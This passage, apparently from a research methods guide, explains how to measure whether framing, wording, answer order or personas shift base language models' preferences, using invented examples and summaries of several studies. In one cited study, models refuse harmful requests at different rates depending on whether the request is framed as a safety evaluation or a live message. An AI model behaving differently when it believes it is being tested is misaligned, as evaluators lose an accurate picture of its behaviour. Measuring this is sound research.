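A researcher can also defend one scale by arguing from how the outcome arises. For language models, that argument could support either scale. Suppose managers in a population always write "always right", cashiers never do, and only two completions are possible. A frame that moves a tenth of the weight from cashiers to managers raises the probability of "always right" by 0.10 from any starting point, but it raises the margin by 0.41 if the probability starts at 0.5 and by 0.81 if it starts at 0.8. By contrast, a frame that multiplies the odds of a wording by 1.5 adds 0.41 to the margin from any starting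 point, but the amount it adds to the probability varies. Real frames may do some of both, so the tester should report D on both scales. If the signs differ, the comparison doesn't establish a direction.

Researchers who write the training documents themselves can invent a set of statements and randomly choose half for narrators to assert, while narrators quote the other half just as often without agreeing. Parallel trends between the halves would then hold on any scale, apart from chance differences. The model might still learn only that some sentences tend to appear without "people say", so the test should use speakers and frames that are absent from the documents.

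### When a frame sharpens or flattens every preference

Log odds can mislead even when no probability is close to 1. Suppose a descriptive frame makes the model less certain about whatever comes next and multiplies every log-odds margin by 0.8. Every preference is then stronger under the assertive frame, so the difference in differences is positive even though endorsement plays no part.

| | Assertive frame | Descriptive frame (× 0.8) | Frame shift |
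|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Control pairs | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| D | | | 0.2 |

The false D arises only because the test pairs start higher. If the starting points were swapped, D would be −0.2. For one-token completions, raising a model's temperature scales the margins in exactly this way. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, so a constant of 1.25 multiplies every margin by 0.8.

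This table has the same margins as the example about being switched off, with the altered model in place of the test pairs and the baseline in place of the controls. Sharpening alone could therefore produce that example's D of 0.2. The problem is harder to avoid there because new documents will usually raise the margin on the test pairs, if only by making the wording familiar. Any frame that flattens preferences then makes the added familiarity look like endorsement.

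One remedy is to match control pairs to test pairs on their starting margin. Control pairs that start at 2.0 would also shift by 0.4, and D would be zero. Matching also helps with the choice of scale, because if two pairs start at the same margin and one ends higher, that one has moved further on every scale that preserves order.

The tester should not match control pairs on the same margins that go into D. If a control pair has an unusually high margin in one frame, part of that margin probably comes from a quirk of the frame's wording. The other frame won't have that quirk, so the pair's margin would tend to be closer to the average there, and the tester would mistake the difference for a frame shift. Matching on starting margins from a separate prompt, or from a different wording of the frame, is safer.

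The other remedy is to estimate the flattening from the control pairs and remove it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, fitted a single multiplier to relate the effects of personas before and after post-training. For frames, the least-squares version is:

g = sum over control pairs of [m(i, assertive) × m(i, descriptive)] / sum over control pairs of [m(i, assertive)²]

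adjusted D = mean over test pairs of [g × m(i, assertive) − m(i, descriptive)]

The table applies this to the three invented examples, treating every pair in a set as if it had the average margin.

| Example | D | Multiplier g | Expected test margin in the descriptive frame | Actual margin | Adjusted D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worked example | 0.2 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 1.7 | 0.12 |
| Pure flattening | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.6 | 0 |
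| Scale example | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.5 | −1.0 |

All three have a D of 0.2, but the adjustment keeps a little over half of the first, removes the second and makes the third strongly negative. The third result isn't credible evidence against endorsement, because a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 could be a halving or a subtraction of 0.3, and the tester can't tell from control pairs near zero which would apply to a margin of 3.0. To estimate the multiplier, the tester needs control pairs whose margins cover the whole range of the test pairs. With enough of them, the tester can also fit a constant.

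Zhou and colleagues prove that multiplying all the effects before or after training by a positive constant doesn't change how well refitted multipliers predict new questions. A uniform change in temperature therefore can't make separate multipliers for different kinds of item look better than one shared multiplier. A tester can check whether one shared multiplier is enough by fitting both versions on some of the control pairs and predicting the rest. If separate multipliers clearly predict better, a single one is too simple, as Zhou and colleagues found for persona effects in some models.

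Even separate multipliers may not suit reports. Hearsay made more of the estimates in Jhang's experiment move the wrong way, and a positive multiplier can shrink a margin but can't reverse it. Matching is safer where there are enough control pairs.

### Choosing the control pairs

A good control pair resembles the test pairs in everything except endorsement. Length, grammar and starting margin are fairly easy to match. Familiarity needs particular care, because the preferred side of a test pair is often a stock phrase, and a frame that reports someone's words may make stock phrases more likely.

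Control pairs that don't involve endorsement are hard to find, since almost any opinion is one that some speaker holds. A baker who asserts that practice makes perfect, for example, is committed to that claim. If commitment also increases the preference shift in the control pairs, subtracting that shift removes part of the effect the tester is looking for. Phrases with a customary word order avoid this problem. "The shelf holds **salt and pepper**" is far more familiar than "the shelf holds **pepper and salt**", but choosing it doesn't express an opinion. However, because these phrases aren't opinions, they can't control for any effect a frame may have on opinions in general.

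It therefore makes sense to run at least two sets of controls, such as fixed phrases and opinions on unrelated matters. If D is positive against the phrases but near zero against the opinions, the assertive frame probably strengthens any opinion, and the result is only weak evidence about customers in particular. Tang compared the target words with both definite phrases ("those things") and indefinite ones ("something"). Across these and other variations in the method, the difference between Mandarin and English kept the same sign in all 165 combinations of model, context and method.

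The choice of control pairs also depends on the speaker. A pair about flour is a poor control if the narrator is a baker, who may have firm views on flour. In the version with two models, the controls must also be pairs that the new documents don't affect. Tice and colleagues' altered model changed its answers even on questions that the documents didn't cover, so control pairs about other aspects of AI behaviour would probably shift along with the test pairs and hide the effect.

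The tester also has to decide which completion in each control pair counts as preferred, because swapping the two reverses the sign of the margin and of the frame shift. If the tester labels them at random, the control margins will average about zero, and their mean won't show any flattening. If the preferred completion in the test pairs is usually the more familiar one, the same should be true of the controls. The tester should decide which completion is more familiar from phrase counts or people's ratings before looking at any margins.

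### Intervals from whole items

D is an average over a limited number of items, and a different selection would give a different value. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty is a bootstrap, which treats the items at hand as a stand-in for all the items that the tester might have written:

1. Draw test pairs at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some pairs will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
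2. Do the same with the control pairs.
3. Bring along every margin that belongs to each drawn pair, in all frames and wordings.
4. Recalculate D, including any matching or multiplier.
5. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing whole items matters because margins for the same item are not independent. Imagine 40 test pairs and 40 control pairs, each in five wordings, with frame shifts that vary between items with a standard deviation of 0.6. If an item's shift is the same in all five wordings, the extra wordings add no information about other items. A D of 0.2 then has an interval of about −0.06 to 0.46. Treating the wordings as 200 separate items per set would give 0.08 to 0.32, which wrongly excludes zero. With this much variation, it takes about 70 pairs in each set for the interval around 0.2 to just exclude zero, and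 about 140 for an 80% chance of detecting a true D of that size. (These figures are invented too, and the variation in a real test could be larger or smaller.)

Several of the experiments above drew whole items in this way. Tang resampled entire sentence templates and recalculated the division by negation each time. Jhang grouped sentences by the photograph they describe, so that two captions of the same photograph would not count as separate evidence. The equivalent for proverbs would be to keep all variants of a saying together.

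Burnat and Davidson show how much can depend on a few items. A single request produced 29 of the 48 harmful answers from post-trained OLMo-3. Their standard test gave p = 0.025 for the difference between the base and post-trained models' frame effects on harmful answers, but a bootstrap over the 20 requests gave p = 0.18. They attribute the gap between the two p-values to the rarity of harmful answers. The difference between the models still had the same direction in 99.5% of the bootstrap samples.

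Resampling items doesn't account for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared four American and four Chinese models on political prompts and on other harmful requests of similar severity. Over 58 matched pairs, the difference in differences was 18.4 percentage points. Without the two most permissive American models, it was −0.9. Reassigning the eight models to the two countries in all 70 possible ways gave p = 0.243, so the original figure was well within what chance could produce. To make a claim about base models in general, a tester needs enough models to resample them as well.

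For their main intervals, Awuni and colleagues resampled 100 questions, keeping all answers to the same question together across models and languages. They then added a wider interval that also resampled their three sets of frame wordings. They present it only as a rough check, because three sets are too few to represent all the ways of phrasing a prompt.

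## Separating a frame effect from the effect of wording

If a tester writes one assertion and one report, the two differ in wording as well as in the speaker's commitment, and any difference in wording shifts log probabilities. Control pairs remove only the part of that shift that they share with the test pairs. To judge whether the rest comes from the frame, the tester needs to know how much the margin shifts when the wording changes but the frame stays the same.

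### Why one wording of each frame is not enough

The table gives invented margins for "always right" over "often wrong" in four assertive and four descriptive wordings. Each wording is seven words followed by "in a shop, the customer is".

| Assertive wording | Margin | Descriptive wording | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a bakery on this street. | 2.3 | On this street, people commonly say that | 1.9 |
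| There is a bakery in this town. | 1.6 | In this town, people commonly say that | 1.4 |
| This street has a bakery on it. | 2.2 | On this street, locals commonly say that | 2.0 |
| A bakery stands here on this street. | 1.9 | On this street, people regularly say that | 1.5 |
| **Average** | **2.0** | **Average** | **1.7** |

The average frame shift is 0.3. But a tester who used only "in this town" for the assertion and "locals" for the report would have found −0.4, and another pair of wordings would have given 0.9. If we treat the wordings as a sample of those the tester might have written, the 95% interval around 0.3 runs from about −0.2 to 0.8. This interval includes zero, so ordinary differences between wordings could explain the shift.

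Real base models are sensitive to wording too. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from scratch, some on an English corpus and some on a Spanish translation of it. On multiple-choice science questions, the smallest English model scored 5.3 points higher than its Spanish counterpart. When the models wrote their own answers, the gap disappeared (33.1% against 33.2%). The usual corrections to log probabilities did not close the multiple-choice gap. Dividing by the number of characters gave a gap of 5.9 points, and subtracting the answer's log probability without the question gave 4.4.

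### One cue in 1,024 wordings

In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, a working paper since revised, Mohammadi (2024) offered models a choice between two flights. Flight A cost $200 and took five hours, and flight B cost $350 and took two. Mohammadi measured the probability of a model answering "A" rather than "B". All four models were post-trained: Qwen 3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B.

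In Muse Glimmer, changing "costs $200" to "costs only $200" raised the probability of the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, making it the more probable answer. This looks like a clear framing effect. Mohammadi then chose ten small edits that don't change the choice itself, such as "Option" for "Flight", "is priced at" for "costs", or a semicolon for a comma. Each edit can be present or absent, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 wordings. The table shows how adding "only" changed the probability of the cheaper flight across all of them.

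| Model | Lowered it | No measurable change | Raised it | Mean change (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 429 | 248 | 347 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 334 | 557 | 133 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,021 | 0 | 3 | −3.02 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 994 | 7 | 23 | −3.04 |

So in Muse Glimmer, the original wording was one of a minority in which the cue worked as intended. With "is priced at" as the only edit, the cue had no effect. Inserting four invisible characters after the question, without the cue, also raised the probability from 0.438 to 0.531. (Qwen's many unchanged cases are partly a limit of measurement, since Mohammadi couldn't resolve changes of 0.31 or less in that model.)

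Some effects persist when the wording changes. In both Gemma models, "only" made the cheaper flight less likely in nearly every wording. That is the opposite of what the cue should do, but the cue does seem to cause it. Even in Muse Glimmer, a different cue, "as much as" before the $350, lowered the probability of the cheaper flight in all 1,024 wordings.

The wordings all combine the same ten edits to one question, so they are less varied than their number suggests. The effect of an edit also depends on the question. Mohammadi tried "only" on eight flight questions with unequal prices, including this one, and with the original wording it lowered Muse Glimmer's probability of the cheaper flight in the other seven.

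### Paraphrases as a noise baseline

A few paraphrases are enough for a rough baseline. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted how often a model's decision flipped when they reframed a dilemma and when they only paraphrased it. The dilemmas came from ethics, medical triage, law and conflicts between social roles. Value-tinted framing retold the scenario to stress a value such as care or free expression. Temporal framing described one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant. Vivid framing turned one option into a more concrete scene. The main test used three post-trained models. Each cell below gives the flip rate under the frame, then under paraphrase.

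| Framing | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% |
| Temporal | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% |
| Vivid | 17.4% / 18.5% | 8.6% / 11.3% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

Value-tinted and temporal framing exceeded the baseline in every model, but vivid framing did not. Without the baseline, a flip rate of 17.4% for vivid framing would have looked like a real effect.

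On moral dilemmas alone, Llama and Mistral were exceptions to the average pattern, with fewer flips under temporal framing than under paraphrase. The value-tinted versions may also have changed more than the framing. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", which arguably means something different. An automatic check rated these versions 4.4 out of 5 for keeping the facts, compared with 4.9 for the other two kinds.

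Flips are also a crude measure, since a model near 50% can flip after a tiny change in probability. When Hwang and colleagues counted only flips that came with a large change, vivid framing did cause more flips than paraphrase did (8.2% versus 6.1% in Mistral, for example). A preference margin avoids this problem because it measures the size of every change.

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, made a similar comparison in log odds. They tested five post-trained models that answer questions about images, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Grok families. In each prompt, a user pressed a wrong answer on the model in one of five ways, such as stating it flatly, claiming authority or saying others agreed. For a subset of the questions, they wrote four wordings of each kind of pressure. The spread between the five kinds was 2.1 times the spread between wordings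 of the same kind. The flat statement remained the most effective, but the order of the weaker kinds changed with the wording.

These comparisons need the same number of wordings on both sides. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) found that scores varied less across three wordings of a persona prompt than across four designs for a simulated participant. But the range of four random numbers is typically about a fifth wider than the range of three, so some of that difference would appear even if wording and design had equally large effects.

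The protocol that Burnat and Davidson published in May 2026 includes the baseline in its design. They wrote two paraphrases of every request and put each in three frames (safety evaluation, live message and standalone request), which makes six prompts per request. The sentence that introduces the request differs between frames only in the clause that names the occasion. The frame effect is the difference between frames, averaged over paraphrases, and the paraphrase effect is the difference between paraphrases, averaged over frames.

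They planned to test whether, within each request, the frame effect is larger in absolute size than the effect of paraphrasing. An ordinary regression coefficient for paraphrase would miss much of the variation due to wording, because the second paraphrase may raise refusals on one request and lower them on another, leaving an average near zero. But they postponed this test to a larger study, so their results from 20 requests don't yet show that the frames mattered more than the wording.

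The study tested the base and post-trained versions of OLMo-3 7B, plus post-trained versions of Mistral Small 3.2, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B). In the matched OLMo pair, the base model refused most often when the request was a live message (36%), while the post-trained model refused most often in a safety evaluation. A baseline from a post-trained model may therefore be a poor guide to its base version.

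### Balancing sources, order and labels

Some prompts contain two sources that disagree. The order of the sources, or the model's liking for one of the words, can then look like a frame effect. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, separated these influences in Gemma 4-e4b. Fitch describes the model as pre-trained, so it is probably a base model. Each prompt contained an official guideline and a newer team update that recommended different words, for example "Agile" and "Waterfall" (two ways of managing a project), and then asked which to use. Fitch ran four versions for each pair of words:

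| Version | Text that comes first | Text that comes second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall |
| 2 | Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile |
| 3 | Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile |
| 4 | Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall |

Let e be the margin of "Waterfall" over "Agile" in each version. Four sums separate the influences:

word preference = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄) / 4

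source effect = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄) / 4

position effect = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄) / 4

residual = (e₁ − e₂ + e₃ − e₄) / 4

The residual should be near zero if the design works. A tester who only swapped the order would have just versions 1 and 2. Their average is the word preference plus the source effect, and the tester could not separate the two. In a pilot without full balancing, word preferences created a false swing of 1.58.

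In the cleanest condition, averaged over 13 word pairs, the source effect was 1.05 in favour of the update, and the position effect was 0.27 in favour of whichever text came first. The other two sums were close to zero. Moving the update from one word to the other changes the margin by twice the source effect, or about 2.1, which multiplies the odds by about eight.

Balancing doesn't remove the influence of phrasing, though. The source effect was about half as large when each text put the recommended word after "is" instead of at the start of the sentence. Across ten conditions, the position effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.88, and Fitch warns against ever quoting it from a single template. The study also covers only one model and one small vocabulary. A guideline and an update differ in authority and date, but the writer asserts the claim in both, so the result doesn't show how the model treats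 hearsay.

The same design would work for a prompt in which a manager and a cashier disagree about customers. The tester would swap who holds which view and who speaks first.

### A procedure for base models

The tester should write several wordings of each frame before looking at any margins. Mohammadi's reason is that someone who chooses a wording after seeing the answers can, knowingly or not, keep the one that gives the result they hoped for.

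A paraphrase of a frame must commit the writer to the same thing as the original. Replacing "people" with "locals" probably does, but replacing "say" with "claim" does not. Mohammadi did not use "would you choose" as a substitute for "do you prefer" because people could dispute whether they mean the same thing. Burnat and Davidson plan to have three people judge each pair of paraphrases with the frame hidden. For paraphrases of the frame itself, raters could instead judge whether two wordings commit the writer to the same thing, without knowing what margins they produced.

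Every item should appear in every wording. Incidental changes, such as "in this town" for "on this street", should appear equally often in both frames so that their effects cancel. Names should be balanced in the same way. If the narrator is always Maria and the reported neighbour is always Tom, the frame shift includes any effect of the names. If the prompt lists both statements, each should come first half the time, as with answer options in opinion surveys.

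The tester should also include placebo frames, which change the words but not the writer's commitment to the slogan. "It so happens on this street that" has seven words and puts the slogan in a clause after "that", just as the report does, but the writer still asserts it. The shift from a plain assertion to this placebo shows roughly the effect of the change in grammar. Even an empty-looking sentence can have a large effect. When Mohammadi told Gemma 4 12B only "You are a consumer", its probability of choosing the cheaper flight fell from 0.915 to 0.562.

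Several placebos give a range of shifts unrelated to commitment. If the report were just another placebo, its shift would be larger than those of 19 others only one time in 20. A report shift that exceeds all 19 is therefore reasonable evidence of a frame effect, provided that the placebos change the text about as much as the report does.

A regression can then divide each margin into parts:

margin = average + frame + item + wording + (item × frame) + remainder

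The item term allows some statements to have higher margins than others, and the item × frame term allows the frame's effect to vary across statements. The wording term treats each template as one draw from the many the tester could have written. With control pairs, the regression also needs a term for pair type and one for type × frame, which estimates the difference in differences.

### How many items and how many wordings

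For a difference in differences D, the uncertainty comes mainly from two sources:

variance of D ≈ 2s² / n + 2w² / k

Here n is the number of pairs in each set (test and control), and s is the standard deviation of the frame shift across items. k is the number of wordings per frame, and w is the standard deviation, across wordings, of the difference between a wording's effect on test pairs and its effect on control pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting D at the usual 5% level, the square root of this variance must be at most D / 2.8.

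If D is 0.2 and s is 0.6, as in the previous section's example, and w is 0.1 (also invented), the square root must be at most 0.071, so the variance must be at most 0.0051. With ten wordings per frame, the second term is 2 × 0.01 / 10 = 0.002. This leaves 0.0031 for the first term, so n must be 0.72 / 0.0031, or about 230.

| Wordings per frame | Pairs needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 3 | No number is enough |
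| 4 | About 7,500 |
| 5 | About 660 |
| 10 | About 230 |
| 20 | About 180 |
| Wording has no effect (w = 0) | About 140 |

Adding items can't make up for too few wordings, because every item shares the same templates. If w were 0.2, the tester would need at least 16 wordings per frame, however many items they used. These figures are slightly optimistic when k is small, because a handful of wordings gives only a rough estimate of w. A pilot with placebos would show whether a w of 0.1 is realistic for the model under test.

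For yes-or-no outcomes such as refusals, the usual approximation is:

pairs needed ≈ 7.85 × share of pairs whose outcome changes / (difference in rates)²

Burnat and Davidson's forecasts fit this formula. They forecast that they would need 103 pairs for the post-trained OLMo-3's gap of 11.8 percentage points between the evaluation and standalone frames, and 884 for the 4.3-point gap between the evaluation and live-message frames. They plan to use 480 requests, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. These forecasts don't include uncertainty from the wording of the frames.

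### What an average over wordings can hide

This procedure averages over wordings, which can hide real differences between frames. "People commonly say that" and "as the old saying goes" both report a claim, but the second may carry more approval. Mohammadi points out that an average near zero may mean either that an edit never matters or that it pushes the answer in different directions depending on the surrounding words. In Muse Glimmer, the average effect of "only" was −0.01, but the word changed the answer's probability in about three quarters of the wordings.

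Janeiro and colleagues avoid averaging for a related reason. They score each answer by its most probable paraphrase because they are testing for knowledge of a fact in any form. This makes sense for knowledge but would be a bad way to measure a frame shift, because with enough wordings, some pairing will almost always show a shift in the hoped-for direction, like the 0.9 in the invented example.

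The tester should report the spread alongside the average, including how many wordings shifted the margin in each direction. The spread distinguishes a frame that moves the margin by less than 0.05 in every wording from one that adds 0.5 in half of them and subtracts 0.5 in the rest, although both may average zero. The tester should also show the results for each wording separately. If one wording differs markedly from the rest on nearly every item, it may be a different frame. The tester can then write new paraphrases of it and try them on new items, because a wording chosen for its extreme result will usually give a less extreme one the next time.

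## How base models answer as particular kinds of people

The frames in the earlier examples identify a speaker in a few words, such as "I own the bakery on this street". Social scientists who want language models to stand in for survey respondents have tried much fuller descriptions, and they can check the results against real people's answers. Their experiments show how much a base model's preferences change with the speaker, and how closely those changes match real differences between groups.

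### Giving the model a person to continue

Persona conditioning means placing a description of a speaker before a question, so that the model continues with that speaker's answer. The table shows five ways to do this for a shop manager.

| Form | Text before the question |
|---|---|
| Earlier survey answer | A multiple-choice question about occupation, with "shop manager" filled in as the answer |
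| Short biography | "I am 45, I live in Ohio and I manage a shop." |
| Instruction to portray someone | "Answer the next question as if you managed a shop." |
| Interview | An interviewer asks what the participant does for a living, and the participant says they manage a shop |
| Backstory | Several paragraphs in which the manager describes their childhood, family and work |

The tester then asks the question in the same format and ends the prompt where the manager's answer would begin. For a multiple-choice question, the tester reads the probability of each option; for an open question, they sample many answers and sort them into categories. Repeating this with a cashier in place of the manager shows how much the answers shift between the two personas.

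The instruction suits post-trained models better than base models, which might continue it with a second instruction, as if writing the rest of a worksheet. The other four forms make it clear that the manager speaks next. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) therefore used different prompts for the two kinds of model. They gave base models an interview transcript in which the participant had just said "I am a Democrat", and ended it where the participant's next answer would start. They told post-trained models to respond as a person with that attribute would.

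### Modest gains in the first large study

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues built a test from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. It has 1,498 questions and includes the answers of 60 US demographic groups. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and the other five had further training, mostly on human feedback.

To compare a model's answers with a group's, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the answer scale, to turn one set of answers into the other. With N answer options, the score is:

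alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

When the prompt included no persona, every model resembled the US public less closely than each of the 60 groups did. The base models came closest to people who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, and on lower incomes. OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people.

Santurkar and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards 22 of the groups on 500 contentious questions, using three kinds of prompt: an earlier survey answer, a biography or an instruction. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group in the prompt, but steering usually improved the match for all groups by a similar factor, so the groups a model had matched badly were still matched less well than the others. The score for each question used whichever of the three prompts came closest to the real answers, so a tester who had to choose one prompt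 in advance would probably have seen a smaller gain.

### Letters, order and near-random answers

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, cast doubt on what such rankings of groups mean. They gave 43 models, both base and post-trained, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. As in the earlier study, they read off the probabilities of the letters "A", "B" and so on. They also shuffled which answer had which letter, and measured each model's bias towards A:

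A-bias = average probability of "A" over all orders − 1 / number of options

All the models had a substantial bias toward the answer labeled A, and many of the smaller ones chose it almost every time. The bias persisted when A was no longer the first option, so it came partly from the letter itself. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex could change GPT-2's responses from mostly male to mostly female.

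When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over all orders of the answer choices, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question, including whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. All the models, base and post-trained, gave answers closer to random choice than to those of the US population or any state.

A model that answers at random scores best against groups whose members disagree most. On a four-option question, it gets an alignment of 1 with an evenly split group, but only 0.64 with a group that splits 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%. In the Pew polls, moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people on low incomes were the most evenly split groups within their categories. Over-65s and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues had found to be poorly represented, were the least evenly split. The ranking of groups may therefore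 have reflected how much each group's members disagreed with each other, rather than whose writing the models had learned from.

Averaging over orders can also hide real preferences, though. Suppose a manager persona favours "agree" over "disagree" by a margin of 0.5, a cashier persona has a margin of −0.5, and the letter A adds 2.0 to the log odds of whichever answer it labels. (These figures are invented.)

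| Persona | Margin when "agree" is A | Margin when "agree" is B | Average margin | Average probability of "agree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Cashier | 1.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.45 |

The average margins recover the true preferences, but the average probabilities don't. Without the letter bias, the probabilities would be 0.62 and 0.38, so averaging the biased probabilities cuts the gap between the personas by more than half. With a stronger letter bias, both averages would be very close to 0.5. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged probabilities, so some of the smaller models may have had preferences that their method couldn't detect. This is less likely to explain the result for the larger models, which had a weaker A-bias. A tester who has to use lettered options can avoid this problem by putting each answer in each position and averaging the margins.

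Later work suggests that position bias varies between models. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 open-weight models with human raters who had judged how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. They concluded that there was no position bias because the probabilities of the options followed the human ratings (a correlation of 0.83) and A was also the most common human choice. This is only indirect evidence, because they never changed the order of the options.

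The base models in that study also matched White raters more closely than Black or Asian raters when the prompt had no persona. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their group comparisons by measuring how often a model's most probable rating was also the group's most common rating, which doesn't depend on how spread out the answers are. Base models' default answers may therefore lean towards some groups for reasons other than the one Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues identified.

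Most of the tests described so far avoid the letters by scoring the words of two opposed statements. Letting the model answer in its own words also avoids them.

### From short labels to life stories

Another possible reason for the modest gains from steering is that a few demographic labels reveal very little about a person. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, tried to give base models more to work with. Their method had four steps:

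1. Prompt a base model with "Tell me about yourself" and save the life story it writes. They collected about 10,000 of these.
2. Add demographic questions after each story and sample several answers, since a story may not settle the narrator's age or income.
3. Match each real survey respondent to the story whose narrator has the most similar demographics.
4. Put the matched story and the respondent's demographics before the survey questions, and ask these one after another, keeping the earlier answers in the prompt.

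In one story, a narrator in their sixties describes going to school hungry and having a mother who couldn't resist buying roses at 29 cents a stem. The story states the narrator's age and background, and conveys some of their values and way of talking. Moon and colleagues report that instruction-tuned models were useless for this task because they wrote short, evasive stories and then gave only positive and helpful answers.

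The table compares backstories with two methods from Santurkar and colleagues on three Pew surveys. The figures are average Wasserstein distances from the human answers, so lower is better.

| Model and survey topic | Short biography | Earlier survey answers | Backstory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, food and medicine | 0.254 | 0.238 | 0.227 |
| Llama-3-70B, politics | 0.348 | 0.371 | 0.313 |
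| Llama-3-70B, AI and human enhancement | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, food and medicine | 0.260 | 0.347 | 0.247 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, politics | 0.359 | 0.429 | 0.392 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, AI and human enhancement | 0.237 | 0.395 | 0.320 |

Backstories did best on all three surveys in Llama, but in Mixtral the short biography beat them on two. Even the best results were much further from the real respondents' answers than two random halves of those respondents were from each other, which Moon and colleagues measured at 0.06 to 0.09. The choice of story mattered about as much as having one. Giving respondents' demographics to randomly chosen stories raised Llama's distance on the first survey from 0.227 to 0.270, which is worse than the short biography.

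In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) then asked whether these personas answer as members of a group would, or only as outsiders imagine they would. The difference is easiest to see in questions about an opposing group. For example, American partisans overestimate how willing the opposing party is to subvert democracy. A model that has mainly learned what Democrats think of Republicans could produce a Republican persona that seems convincing but doesn't answer as real Republicans do.

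Kang and colleagues found that earlier methods, including the 2024 backstories, produced only this outsider's version. They did better with long interviews, which were also written by base models and averaged 2,500 tokens. A second model removed answers that contradicted earlier ones or turned into computer code. Personas based on these interviews came up to 87% closer to human answers.

Tests of endorsement face the same risk. Customers presumably write much of the text about cashiers, so a model answering as a cashier may well answer the way customers imagine a cashier would.

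### The case for base models as persona mixtures

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, by Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), argues that researchers who simulate people should use base models by default. Its premise is that a base model averages over many possible authors. A short list of traits fits very many people, so the model may write as someone with a brother in one run and as an only child in the next. To make the model stay with one person, the tester has to keep the new details in the prompt or start with a long backstory.

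The evidence comes from seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and five collections of conversations. The base models predicted real people's replies about as well as their own, while the instruction-tuned models predicted their own much better than people's. On the three collections tested, the base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, where 1 means indistinguishable.

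In one example about planning a day of sightseeing, a person with a private list of preferences answers "how are you doing today?" by saying they are fine. The base model gives the same answer, but the instruction-tuned model immediately generates a request for places with outdoor seating that are careful about COVID. Across model families, messages from instruction-tuned models contained 2.8 to 6.6 preferences on average, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

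The argument is stronger for how people talk than for what they think, because a reply can sound human and still express an opinion that is rare in the group it is meant to represent. The theory assumes that the training text represents people fairly, but the paper acknowledges that web text has its own biases. The paper also notes that base models sometimes drift off topic, lose track of a speaker's intentions in long conversations, and can't easily leave out knowledge that the persona wouldn't have.

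### Free-text answers to 59 survey questions

In August 2026, Grief-Albert and colleagues published a direct comparison of base and post-trained models on opinions. They tested both versions of Qwen3-14B, Olmo-3-7B and Olmo-3-32B (for which the post-trained model is version 3.1). The 59 questions came from a 2019 Pew survey on economic issues, and each had four possible answers. The models answered with no persona and as six kinds of people: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, people with high incomes and Protestants.

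Each model wrote 100 free-text answers per question and persona without seeing the answer options. Another language model then assigned the answers to the four options. It could classify 79% to 87% of the base models' answers, depending on the model, and its choices matched a human coder's in 74% of 200 sampled cases.

The table gives averages over the seven conditions. Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it does not depend on how far apart the answer options are. The last column gives the size of the differences between the six groups in the model relative to the human data, where 1 means they are equally large.

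| Model | Wasserstein distance from people | Total variation distance from people | Size of group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.457 | 0.263 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.703 | 0.458 | 2.24 |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 0.415 | 0.248 | 0.66 |
| Olmo-3-7B, post-trained | 0.573 | 0.372 | 2.01 |
| Olmo-3-32B, base | 0.443 | 0.274 | 0.70 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, post-trained | 0.643 | 0.427 | 2.06 |
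| Even split over the options | 0.582 | 0.271 | |

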